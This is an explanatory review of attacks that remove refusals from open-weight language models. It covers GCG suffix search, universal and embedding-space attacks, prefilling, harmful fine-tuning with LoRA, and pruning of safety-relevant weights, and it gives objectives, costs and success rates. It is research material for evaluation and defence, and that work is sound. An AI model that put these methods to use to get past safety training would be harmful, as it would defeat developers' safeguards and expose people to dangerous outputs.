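# Fine-Tuning and Abliteration versus Adversarial Prompts as Attacks on Open-Weight Language Models

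## What an attacker who holds the weights can change

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Developers usually train such a model to decline harmful requests. An attacker can try to get around this training by finding an adversarial prompt, which is an input designed to make the model do what it was trained to refuse, or by altering the model itself until it stops refusing. The attacker can alter it through fine-tuning, which is more training, or abliteration, which deletes from the parameters the internal signal that carries refusal.

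Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG, published in 2023), the best-known automatic method for finding adversarial prompts, can be run only by someone who has a model's parameters. That person could also edit them. One could therefore argue that editing requires so few resources and works so well that an attacker who holds the parameters has no realistic use for searching for prompts. Understanding what this argument assumes requires knowing what the parameters are and what else their holder can do with them.

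### Weights, activations and refusals

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models with a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. The larger model turns each incoming token into a vector, a list of 2,880 numbers, and passes the vector through 36 layers. Each layer computes a correction and adds it to the vector, so a vector h leaves the layer as h + f(h), where f also depends on the vectors of earlier tokens. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

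A model's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes an input. They differ with every input and last only as long as the run. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine what each layer computes, and they stay the same between runs. The larger gpt-oss model has 116.8 billion parameters, stored in a file of about 61 gigabytes that fits on a single high-end graphics processor.

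To set the weights during training, the developer runs the model on an example and scores the output with a number called the loss, which is low when the output is close to the wanted one. A second calculation, running backwards through the layers, yields the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss. The developer then changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The same method can be used to calculate how the loss depends on an activation or on the input while the weights stay fixed. Anyone who holds the weights can compute all of these gradients, but a customer who uses the model through a company's website cannot.

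After the main training run, the developer adds refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. OpenAI, for example, trained the gpt-oss models to refuse "illicit advice", among other things. Refusal training adjusts the same weights with the same kind of update as all other training, rather than adding a separate filter for requests. Further training can therefore, at least in principle, reverse those changes.

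A company that runs a model on its own servers can back up the model's refusals by filtering its answers and monitoring accounts. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues point out in *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) that nobody can enforce an output filter on a copy that runs on someone else's machine. They list OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini 3 as closed, and Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4 and Google's Gemma 4 among the models with open weights. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model after release, and Zingg and colleagues conclude that developers must check its security beforehand, assuming that attackers will tamper with it.

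### Three places to intervene

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes input-space attacks, which change the text that goes into the model, from tampering attacks, which change its activations or weights.

An attacker who works through the input chooses tokens. Because tokens are discrete, the attacker can use a gradient to find a direction in which to change the prompt but cannot take a small step in that direction. Exhaustive search is also infeasible. Che and colleagues note that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, and the gpt-oss vocabulary allows about 10^106 such strings. Someone who runs the model has slightly more options than an ordinary user because they also control the text that follows the question. They can write a compliant opening to the model's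 answer and let the model continue from there, which is called prefilling.

Because activations are continuous, an attacker who can write to them is in the same position as someone altering the pixels of an image, where small steps along a gradient work well (*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, 2023). In an early experiment, reported in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023), Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues skipped the search for tokens and adjusted the vectors into which the model converts them, without requiring the result to correspond to any word. Against Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat, this drew an affirmative opening to every harmful request in the test set, after 8.8 forward and backward passes on average. By their account, that is several orders of magnitude faster than attacks on tokens. They counted compliant openings, not finished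 answers, and some of the answers decayed into repetition. Still, the experiment shows that following gradients is quick and that prompt search is slow because its result must consist of real tokens, a requirement that someone running a private copy can ignore.

A change to the activations works only while the attacker's software repeats it in every run, but an attacker needs to change the weights only once. After the attacker saves the altered weights, every run uses them, whatever the prompt, and every copy of the file contains them. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, rank white-box attacks from shallowest to deepest: prompts found with gradients, steering of the model's output probabilities, and retraining, which they call the most invasive and the most durable.

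### A rule made for other people's classifiers

"White-box" here means that the attacker has the model's weights and internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs. For most of the field's history, the rules did not allow such an attacker to change the weights, even when doing so would have helped.

Those rules come from research on adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a machine learning system err, such as an image with a few altered pixels that a classifier then mislabels. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, set out the standard form. A threat model states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and "white-box" belongs under knowledge: the attacker knows the model and its parameters completely. The capabilities are much narrower. Given an input x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for the altered input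 x′ that achieves

max L(f(x′), y), over all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε,

where f is the model, L is the loss, D measures how far x′ is from x, and ε is a small limit. The maximum runs over x′ alone; f is a constant. Carlini and colleagues do mention that an unconstrained attacker might flip bits in the network's weights, and they put such attacks out of scope, since no defence of the intended kind could survive them. *Optimizing Information Loss Towards Robust Neural Networks* (2020) is typical of the papers that followed this pattern: its attacker observes gradients, activations and weights but may change only the input.

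Forbidding the attacker to change the weights makes sense when the defender runs the model. The examples in Carlini and colleagues include a spam filter, a malware detector and the vision system of a self-driving car. A spammer who obtains the filter's weights and retrains a private copy to pass all spam achieves nothing, because the mail provider's copy still blocks it. The spammer can influence that copy only through the messages it receives. The rules let the attacker read the weights as a precaution in case they leak, following Kerckhoffs' principle, an old principle of security engineering that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. The restriction on changing them is still sound wherever the defender runs the model. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which examines defences built on a language model's activations, gives its attacker the weights, the gradients and the defence's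 detection thresholds, but forbids changes to the weights; it studies a deployed system, which the defender runs.

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how threat models loosened when the field turned to language models. The field first dropped the limit on how far an attacker could change the input. With images, a limit such as ε made sense, because swapping a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog is no attack on a cat detector. A language model is never supposed to give a harmful answer, whatever the input, so there is no natural limit on the inputs an attacker may use. The field then also let attackers alter the model. In the older problems, even the strongest attackers could not change what the model does. According to the paper, attackers now need not preserve the model's general capabilities as long as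 they obtain the harmful information, which allows fine-tuning and pruning (removing weights).

They add that an attacker with the same freedom over an image classifier could trivially succeed by training it to have low accuracy. A ruined classifier on the attacker's own machine harms nobody, but working instructions for a weapon can harm people no matter which copy of a model wrote them.

Rando and colleagues have reservations about the change. An attacker who can alter both the input and the model is strictly stronger than one who can alter only the input. Defences against the stronger attacker are also harder to evaluate, partly because gradients over the weights often have a thousand times as many dimensions as gradients over the input. Rando and colleagues also note the opposing view that the field has finally moved from toy problems to real ones. Pre-release testing was slow to adjust.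 In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an OpenAI study, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that recent open-weight releases came with measurements of how often the released version refuses unsafe prompts, which give little information about how the model will behave after a determined attacker modifies it.

### The argument and its premises

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked whether a motivated attacker would bother with adversarial examples at all. Their best-known case concerns research showing that carefully designed stickers could make a vision system misread a stop sign. Designing the stickers takes effort and expertise, and they may not work on the system a car actually uses. An attacker could instead knock the sign over, which is easier and "tricks" the car every time.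 They argue that assessing an attack model includes weighing how easy the attack is against how effective it will be, and that an easier route to the same goal is a sign that the attack model has missed something.

The argument about open-weight models applies this reasoning to prompt search:

1. The attacker wants harmful output from a copy of the model that the attacker controls.
2. Editing that copy is cheap.
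3. One edit works for all requests.
4. The edited model stays capable.
5. Therefore, for this attacker, prompt search is dominated.

An option is dominated when a rival is at least as good on every criterion the attacker cares about and better on at least one. Five criteria matter here. Success is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, which researchers report as the attack success rate. Resources are the computing time and money an attack uses. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) likewise adds computational effort to the usual description of an attacker, to model real attacks more closely. Breadth is the number of different requests that one piece of work covers. Quality of output is whether the answers are correct and useful, and skill is what the attacker has to know.

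If prompt search beats editing on a single count that the attacker cares about, editing does not dominate it, even if nearly every attacker would still choose to edit. The weaker conclusion that editing is usually the better choice could still hold. Premises 2 to 4 describe editing alone, while the conclusion compares it with prompt search, so they support the conclusion only if they are read as comparisons. For example, an edit that costs a few dollars is cheap, but it would still lose on cost to a search that costs less.

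Premise 1 is about attackers' aims and circumstances, so no benchmark can test it. The relevant evidence is about whom they attack and what they use. The premise leaves out attackers who cannot edit the target.

Premise 2 can be tested by measuring the compute and skill that attacks require. Che and colleagues counted the forward and backward passes in their own attacks and found tampering more efficient than state-of-the-art input-space methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges that many users lack the ability or incentive to remove safeguards from open-weight models, and that highly motivated malicious actors are the concern. A safeguard would count against the premise only if it survived every kind of edit to the weights, since an attacker needs only one easy method. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) notes that TAR and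 SEAM, two safeguards meant to withstand changes to the weights, assume an attacker who must use fine-tuning, and that earlier work had not tested them against abliteration or prefilling.

Premise 3 covers both success and breadth. To test them, an evaluator gives the edited model requests that were not used in making the edit, across many kinds of harm, and counts the harmful answers. Prompts can be general too, which makes the comparison with them less one-sided. Che and colleagues built all their attacks, including the input-space ones, to work for any request. The harmful answers need to be counted carefully because, according to Rando and colleagues, many automated judges treat any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even when its content is harmless.

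Whether an edited model still gives good answers has to be shown separately from whether it complies, by comparing its abilities before and after the edit. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe prompts and brought refusals close to zero while keeping its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) warns that attacks on a model's internals often damage its abilities, so that it complies but gets the answer wrong, although in the study's tests on standard Llama models such attacks improved the harmful answers in all three domains. Attackers who need only a crude answer may not mind some damage. For those who do, the edited model's answers also have to be compared with the ones the original model gives once an adversarial prompt has got past its refusals.

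## Searching for adversarial prompts with gradients

GCG changes only the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) appended a short string of tokens, called the suffix, to a harmful request and used a program to revise the suffix until the model began to comply. Before then, people had mostly devised jailbreaks by hand, and attempts to automate the search had not produced reliable attacks.

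### A compliant opening as the target

A search needs a number to improve. An attacker could pick a complete harmful answer and measure how likely the model is to produce it, but that would single out one wording where many would serve, and the suffix would fit only one request. Zou and colleagues settled for the first few words. They looked for the suffix that makes the model most likely to begin its reply with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request. In symbols, the search looks for the suffix s that minimises

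L(s) = −[log p(t₁ | x, s) + log p(t₂ | x, s, t₁) + … + log p(tₘ | x, s, t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)].

Here x is the harmful request, s is the suffix (20 tokens in the paper's experiments), t₁ to tₘ are the tokens of the compliant opening, and p is the probability the model assigns to a token given the preceding text. Each logarithm is zero when the probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability shrinks, so L is close to zero only when the model assigns the whole opening a probability close to 1. The weights, which determine p, stay fixed throughout.

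The opening matters because a model chooses each token based on all the text so far, including its own. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) hypothesize in *Sockpuppetting* that a model may be most likely to refuse a harmful request, but once its response begins with agreement, it is plausibly most likely to answer. The restatement matters too, because if the target were only "Sure", a suffix could reach it by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke.

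### Why text is harder to optimise than pixels

Because tokens are discrete, the search cannot follow the gradient in small steps, as it could with pixels. One workaround is to treat tokens as continuous during the search, then round the result to the nearest real tokens. Hu, Yu and colleagues explain in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (NeurIPS 2024) that this tends to fail because the best continuous solution usually lies far from any real token, so rounding makes the loss jump. Zou and colleagues tried two earlier methods of this kind, and neither produced any of the target harmful strings.

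GCG uses the gradient only to suggest which tokens to swap. It represents each token of the suffix as a list with one entry per token in the vocabulary, with a 1 in that token's entry and 0 in all the others. The gradient with respect to this list estimates how the loss would change if each token in the vocabulary replaced the current one. Llama models have a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* by Zou, Wang and colleagues. A suffix of 20 tokens therefore allows roughly 640,000 single swaps, and GCG can rank all of them by their estimated effect with one backward pass.

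The ranking is rough because, as *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) points out, a gradient is a linear approximation that predicts the effect of a tiny change, and swapping a token is a larger one. GCG therefore shortlists promising tokens for each position, runs the model on a random sample of swaps from the shortlists, and keeps the prompt with the lowest true loss. It then repeats the process from that prompt. The finished suffix is usually a string of word fragments and punctuation that means nothing to a human reader.

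The gradient's contribution to GCG is less clear than the method's name suggests. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) replaced GCG's gradient-based shortlists with random swaps. This made the search worse, so the gradient does provide useful information. But random swaps combined with a better objective beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin. Most of the search's success seems to come from testing candidates, which also uses most of the compute.

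### One suffix per request, or one for all

An attacker who runs a new search for each of n requests, using c units of compute per search, uses n × c in total. A universal suffix, one that works on requests it was not built for, takes a single larger search and then almost no further compute. This difference matters to the argument for editing weights, which rests partly on the premise that a single edit covers all requests. Editing has a large advantage in breadth over separate searches and a much smaller one over a universal suffix that works.

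To find a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues added up the losses for 25 requests and looked for one suffix that lowered the total. They got better results by starting with one request and adding the next only when the suffix worked on the earlier ones. They tested the method on AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions they wrote, and mainly attacked Vicuna-7B and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. With a separate suffix for each of 100 requests, they succeeded on 99% with Vicuna and 56% with Llama 2. With one universal suffix per model, they succeeded on 98% of 100 new requests with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2. These 2023 results established that universal suffixes exist, although the models were small and weak by current standards and the scoring was lenient.

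The higher figure for the universal suffix on Llama 2 is odd, because one would expect a suffix built for a single request to do better. Later work suggests that the two kinds are not sharply distinct. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that a suffix built for one request on one model can already be universal. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) tested 1,200 single-request suffixes for Google's Gemma2-2B on 741 harmful instructions and found that some worked on far more instructions than others.

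Universal suffixes have worked less well on newer models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) built one for each of three models from 25 requests and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.29 on the requests used in the search and 0.28 on new ones, so its suffix generalised almost perfectly but was mediocre on both sets. The two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, scored below 0.05.

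### What a search costs

Hu and colleagues say GCG takes hundreds of thousands of queries and up to an hour for hard cases. The number of queries follows from the standard settings, since 500 steps with 512 candidates per step require 256,000 queries for one suffix (*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, 2025).

Clock time depends heavily on the hardware and on how the attacker batches the work, so *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) recommends counting arithmetic operations instead. For Llama 3.1 8B, *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) gives 3.3 × 10^14 operations for one GCG step and 3.8 × 10^12 for generating a 256-token answer. A full run of 500 steps therefore takes about as many operations as generating 43,000 such answers.

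A universal search takes even more compute than a search for a single request, because the program has to test each candidate on every request in the set. With 25 requests, each step takes up to 25 times as much compute. If both kinds of search need the same number of steps and the universal search succeeds, it takes less compute than separate searches once the attacker has more than about 25 requests.

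Most single searches take well under an hour because the program stops when it finds a suffix that works. Hu and colleagues timed GCG and their own successor to it, ADC+, on AdvBench with one high-end graphics processor. ADC+ starts with a blend of tokens at each position, pushes each blend towards a single token as the loss falls, and finishes with a short run of GCG if it has not yet succeeded.

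| Target model | GCG: success | GCG: average time | ADC+: success | ADC+: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 53.8% | 20.6 min | 96.5% | 8.2 min |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 99.4% | 3.0 min | 99.8% | 1.6 min |
| Zephyr-7B-β | 98.1% | 13.2 min | 98.8% | 6.1 min |

By 2024 the time per request had fallen by about half, and the success rate on the hardest of the three models had nearly doubled. But each request still took minutes of computing.

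Other successors to GCG reduce computation in other ways. *Faster-GCG* (2024) keeps a record of tested suffixes to avoid testing them again. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) estimates the gradient without a backward pass. This can save little at GCG's standard settings, because each step has only one backward pass but tests 512 candidates, and the method doesn't reduce the testing. *SALSA* (2026) makes a larger change by training a generator on suffixes from earlier searches and then sampling new ones from it, so the attacker only has to run the compute-intensive searches once.

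Gradient search can also be slow. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) used a toy test in which the forbidden output was the word "purple", and finding an adversarial suffix took an average of 12 hours on one processor.

### Compliance without a harmful answer

The GCG objective rewards a response's opening words, whether or not the rest of the response answers the harmful request. Geisler and colleagues show a case in which GCG made Gemma 1.1 7B more than 60% likely to start with the target words, but the model then finished its response harmlessly. The universal suffixes for the Qwen2.5 models failed differently, because the models complied but wrote about unrelated subjects, such as Marvel characters and fitness tips.

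The scoring method can hide such failures. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) scored the same attacks twice, first by looking for stock refusal phrases and then by asking GPT-4o whether the answer was harmful. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the success rate fell from 93.3% with the first method to 62.6% with the second. Older success rates based on phrase matching are probably too high as well, though by how much will vary with the model.

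Geisler and colleagues changed the objective instead. Their version samples answers from the target during the search, has a second model judge how harmful they are, and adjusts the prompt to make the harmful ones more likely. On 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, the success rate against Llama 3 8B rose from 35% to 73%. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks* reports that each step takes about four times as many operations as a GCG step.

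Tan and colleagues attacked one of the more recent targets, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and got harmful answers to 4.0% of AdvBench requests and 12.3% of a set of harmful coding requests. They attribute the low figures to the model's size, but their three targets came from three different developers, which could also explain the difference. Each search also tested only about 20,000 candidates, less than a tenth of the standard number, so the low figures are weak evidence of how well the model would withstand a longer search.

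*Claudini* (2026) gives a better idea of what a well-funded search can do. It compared 33 existing methods, most of them descendants of GCG, using a fixed number of operations, and then had AI agents design new ones. The agents mostly recombined and tuned known tricks. The target was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and an attack succeeded if the model classified a harmful request as safe. On 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best existing method succeeded 47.5% of the time and the agents' best method 80%. These figures aren't comparable to rates of harmful answers, but they show that prompt search was still improving quickly in 2026.

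Nonsense text is a further weakness where prompts are filtered. A filter can reject text with high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns it low probability. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* tries to avoid this by taking its candidate tokens from a model trained to fill gaps in ordinary text. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis note that earlier methods aimed at suffixes that are readable or take less compute to find had lower success than GCG under the original test conditions. Attackers who run a private copy of the model can ignore this weakness because they have no reason to install a filter.

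### The target's training

In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (TACL, 2025), Meade, Patel and Reddy ran GCG on a range of open models and found that success depended strongly on how a model had learned to refuse. Some models had learned only by imitating example answers, while others had also gone through preference optimisation, which trains a model on judgements about which of two answers is better. They built each suffix, which they call a trigger, from 25 requests, let the search run for up to 24 hours, and then measured how much the trigger raised the share of harmful answers.

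After 100 steps, the triggers had raised that share by at least 40 percentage points on the imitation-trained models but had not raised it on Llama-2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B-β, both of which had gone through preference optimisation. Three triggers built directly on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised the share by an average of 4 points, and two of them drew no harmful answers. Meade and colleagues add that their searches took more computing power than an average attacker has.

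Preference optimisation cannot be the whole explanation. Meade and colleagues trained two versions of a small 1.3-billion-parameter model, one with preference optimisation and one without, and both broke equally easily. They suspect that scale or the amount of training data also matters.

Meade and colleagues' finding that it is extremely hard to find one trigger for many requests with GCG is in tension with other results. Zou and colleagues reported 84% on Llama-2-7B-Chat with a universal suffix, although they used less varied requests and laxer scoring. Using a separate suffix for each request, Hu and colleagues broke the same model on 96.5% of requests and the 13-billion-parameter version on 56.5% of HarmBench. Breaking these models one request at a time with a better search is evidently easier than finding a universal trigger with GCG.

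Models trained to resist attack show the same pattern. On HarmBench, GCG had no success against Zephyr-R2D2, which was trained on adversarial prompts, while ADC+ reached 26.5%. Geisler and colleagues changed the objective and raised the success rate from 2% to 23% against a version of Llama 3 8B protected by circuit breakers, which act on the model's internal activations. *Snare* (2026) reports 0% for GCG against a model trained to mislead suffix searches, even when the search ran for 4,000 steps instead of 1,000. Given the results against the earlier defences, GCG's failure alone is weak evidence that a stronger search would also fail.

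### Doing without real tokens

GCG searches only for text that makes a compliant opening likely, but someone who runs the model can write that opening themselves, which is called prefilling. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis tried three simple openings on 100 AdvBench requests and counted a request as a success if any of them worked. They succeeded on 99% of requests with Qwen3-8B, 90% with Llama-3.1-8B and 22% with Gemma-7B, up to 82 points more than GCG achieved with a separate suffix for each request. A compliant opening is not always enough, as the Gemma result shows. The two authors also used gradients to search for text to place inside the model's answer, which beat a universal GCG suffix by up to 64 points on Llama-3.1-8B.

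An embedding-space attack goes a step further towards the weights: the attacker skips the tokens and adjusts their vectors, called embeddings, directly. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, used the update

e_new = e − α · sign(∇L),

where e is the set of adversarial vectors placed after the request, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to those vectors, sign keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative, and α is the size of the step. The loss is the same in kind as GCG's, but all positions change at once, and the program has no shortlist of candidates to test.

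These vectors can also be universal. Schwinn and colleagues built one set from 130 requests, a quarter of their data, and tried it on the rest. After 30 steps it succeeded 88.8% of the time, as often as a version of Llama 2 that they had fine-tuned for 50 steps, and after 90 steps it reached 93.6%. They conclude that the attack is more efficient than fine-tuning. That holds for the one fine-tuning run they compared it with, but a different run might have been more efficient. They also did not check whether the answers were correct, and neither does much of the research on GCG.

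Like a prompt, the vectors work only in runs where the attacker supplies them. But no one can type them into a chat window, and, as Schwinn and colleagues noted in their earlier work, they do not transfer to another model, because each model has its own embeddings. An attacker can try a suffix of real tokens on other models, though *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found that suffixes built on Qwen3-4B succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5. Transfer does not matter to an attacker who only wants answers from a private copy.

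## Removing refusals by fine-tuning

Someone with a private copy of a model can also remove its refusals by training it instead of changing the prompt, which researchers call harmful fine-tuning. Companies use the same kind of training to adapt a model to their own documents or customers. In the first published experiments, ten examples were enough to seriously damage a model's refusals.

### What goes in and what comes out

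The attacker needs the model's weights and a set of examples, each of which pairs a request the model would refuse with an answer that complies. The training program adjusts the weights so that these answers become more likely. In symbols, it minimises

L(θ) = −Σᵢ Σₜ log p(aᵢ,ₜ | uᵢ, aᵢ,<ₜ; θ),

where θ is the weights, uᵢ is the i-th request, aᵢ,ₜ is the t-th token of the answer to it, and aᵢ,<ₜ is the part of the answer before that token. This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, whatever the examples contain. It also has the same form as the loss in GCG, but here the text stays fixed and θ changes, so the program can follow the gradient in small steps instead of testing candidates.

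The fine-tuned model has the same size and format as the original and runs on the same software. If the training has worked, it also complies with harmful requests that were not among the training examples, and those requests need no special wording.

Training every weight takes far more memory than running the model, because the program has to keep a gradient and usually some running averages for each one. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this. Where the model multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, LoRA computes

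h = Wx + BAx

and trains only A and B, two thin matrices. Suppose W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, or 16 million numbers. If A reduces the 4,000 entries of x to 10 and B expands them to 4,000 again, A and B together have 80,000 numbers, half a percent as many. B starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as before.

Since W stays fixed, the program can also store it at lower precision. A model with 70 billion parameters takes 70 to 80 gigabytes of memory at 8 bits per weight and at least 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, according to *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023).

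Once one person has trained the add-on, others can use it without training anything themselves. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports that an add-on that removes refusals from Meta's Llama 3 takes up less than 100 megabytes, and that anyone can attach it to their own copy of the model.

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) found that, in models that process both images and text, LoRA led to more harmful answers than full fine-tuning on the same data, even though LoRA trains fewer parameters. The data included some harmful examples. When these were removed, the two methods gave similar results, so LoRA seems to pick up a few harmful examples more readily.

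### The founding experiments

Three groups published fine-tuning attacks on Llama 2 in October 2023. Meta had put a great deal of effort into the model's refusals.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune on its servers. They tested both on 330 harmful instructions that did not overlap with the training examples. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and they counted only answers that scored 5 as harmful. Training Llama on ten examples, which took five updates to the weights, raised its rate of harmful answers from 0.3% to 50.0%. Fifty examples raised it to 80.3%, and a hundred raised it no further.

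In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned each of eight open-weight models from five organisations on 100 examples. They then tested the models on 200 questions from three categories of harm left out of the training. The models broke the safety rules on between 0% and 25.5% of the questions before training, and on between 98.0% and 99.5% afterwards. The training examples were all in English, yet the altered Llama-2-13B-Chat also answered 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French. This is good evidence that one edit works for all requests, because a model that had only memorised new answers would not have generalised to untrained subjects and other languages.

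Lermen and his co-authors showed that the method also worked on the largest Llama 2 model, which had 70 billion parameters and was the most capable open-weight model at its release. They wrote a test of 783 harmful requests. The original model refused 744 of them, and the altered model refused 5. A human annotator read the altered model's answers to check the automatic count. They did not publish the altered weights or the training data.

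| Experiment | Model | Examples | Reported cost | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 100 | not given | harmful answers | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | under $0.20 | harmful answers | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 100 | under 1 GPU-hour | rule-breaking answers | 0% | 99.5% |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | not published | under $200 | refusals | 95% | 0.6% |

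The last row counts refusals, so it is not directly comparable with the others.

The computing cost soon fell. *Badllama 3* removed the refusals from Llama 3 8B in five minutes for under $0.50 and from the 70-billion-parameter version in 45 minutes for under $2.50, on a single processor. Newer training methods cut the times to one minute for the smaller model and 30 minutes for the larger. The $200 that Lermen and colleagues budgeted also paid for generating the examples, so the cost fell less steeply than a direct comparison with that figure suggests.

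### Why so little training is enough

Developers train models to refuse using a hundred thousand examples or more, but fine-tuning on a hundred examples removes the refusals. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) attribute much of this imbalance to refusal training mostly changing the first few tokens of an answer. Once a harmful answer has begun, they argue, the rest is about as likely as it was before refusal training. They call this shallow safety alignment.

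Suppose the first token determines whether the model refuses, and the model refuses 99% of the time. The odds of refusing are 99 to 1, and the natural logarithm of these odds, the log-odds, is about 4.6. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts log-odds z into a probability p. If training lowers the log-odds by 9.2, to −4.6, the model refuses only 1% of the time, even if training changes nothing else about how it answers.

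The ordinary loss also concentrates the training on this decision. While the compliant first token has a probability of 1%, it adds −log 0.01 = 4.6 to the loss, and the gradient with respect to its log-odds has size 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. A later token with a probability of 99% adds only 0.01 to the loss and has a gradient of 0.01. An attacker would have to change a model's behavior at many points if the model could still break off and refuse later in the answer. With a 5% chance of refusing at each of the next 100 tokens, such a model would finish the answer only 0.6% of the time even after a compliant first token, since 0.95^100 ≈ 0.006.

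Real models resemble the shallow case. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in response to 96.1% of the 330 harmful instructions. The base model, without refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. When Qi and colleagues started the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. A developer can make a model look safe by teaching it little more than to open with a refusal. Standard refusal training also does little to teach it more. People who write example answers for training do not start by giving harmful instructions and then change to a refusal, and a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever goes on to produce harmful text that the developer could penalise.

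They then tracked a harmful fine-tuning run step by step. The loss and gradients were largest at the first few tokens, where the model's probabilities also changed most. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

The same researchers found stronger evidence that the early tokens matter by altering the training loss to keep the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values. After training on harmful examples with this loss, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% after training with the ordinary loss. For a Gemma model, the rates were 1.9% and 81.6%. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could impose this restriction, but someone training a private copy would use the ordinary loss.

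The shallowness of refusals does not fully explain why fine-tuning removes them. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to break off and refuse partway through a harmful answer, prefilling with 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer succeeded less than 5% of the time, down from between 42% and 57%. Harmful fine-tuning still made the model comply with harmful requests, though less often in several cases. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) likewise extends refusal further into the answer and reports better resistance to prefilling. A model's internal signals of harm also persist further into an answer than its refusals do. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that when the markers that open the model's turn are inserted partway through an answer, the activations at those markers distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly the longer the answer runs.

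A second explanation is that refusals depend on a small share of the weights. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each weight in two Llama 2 chat models contributed to refusing harmful requests and to performing ordinary tasks. The weights they identified as important for refusals but not for ordinary tasks made up about 3% of the total. Setting these to zero raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. Removing the weights that mattered most for refusals, whether or not ordinary tasks also needed them, cut accuracy to about 35%.

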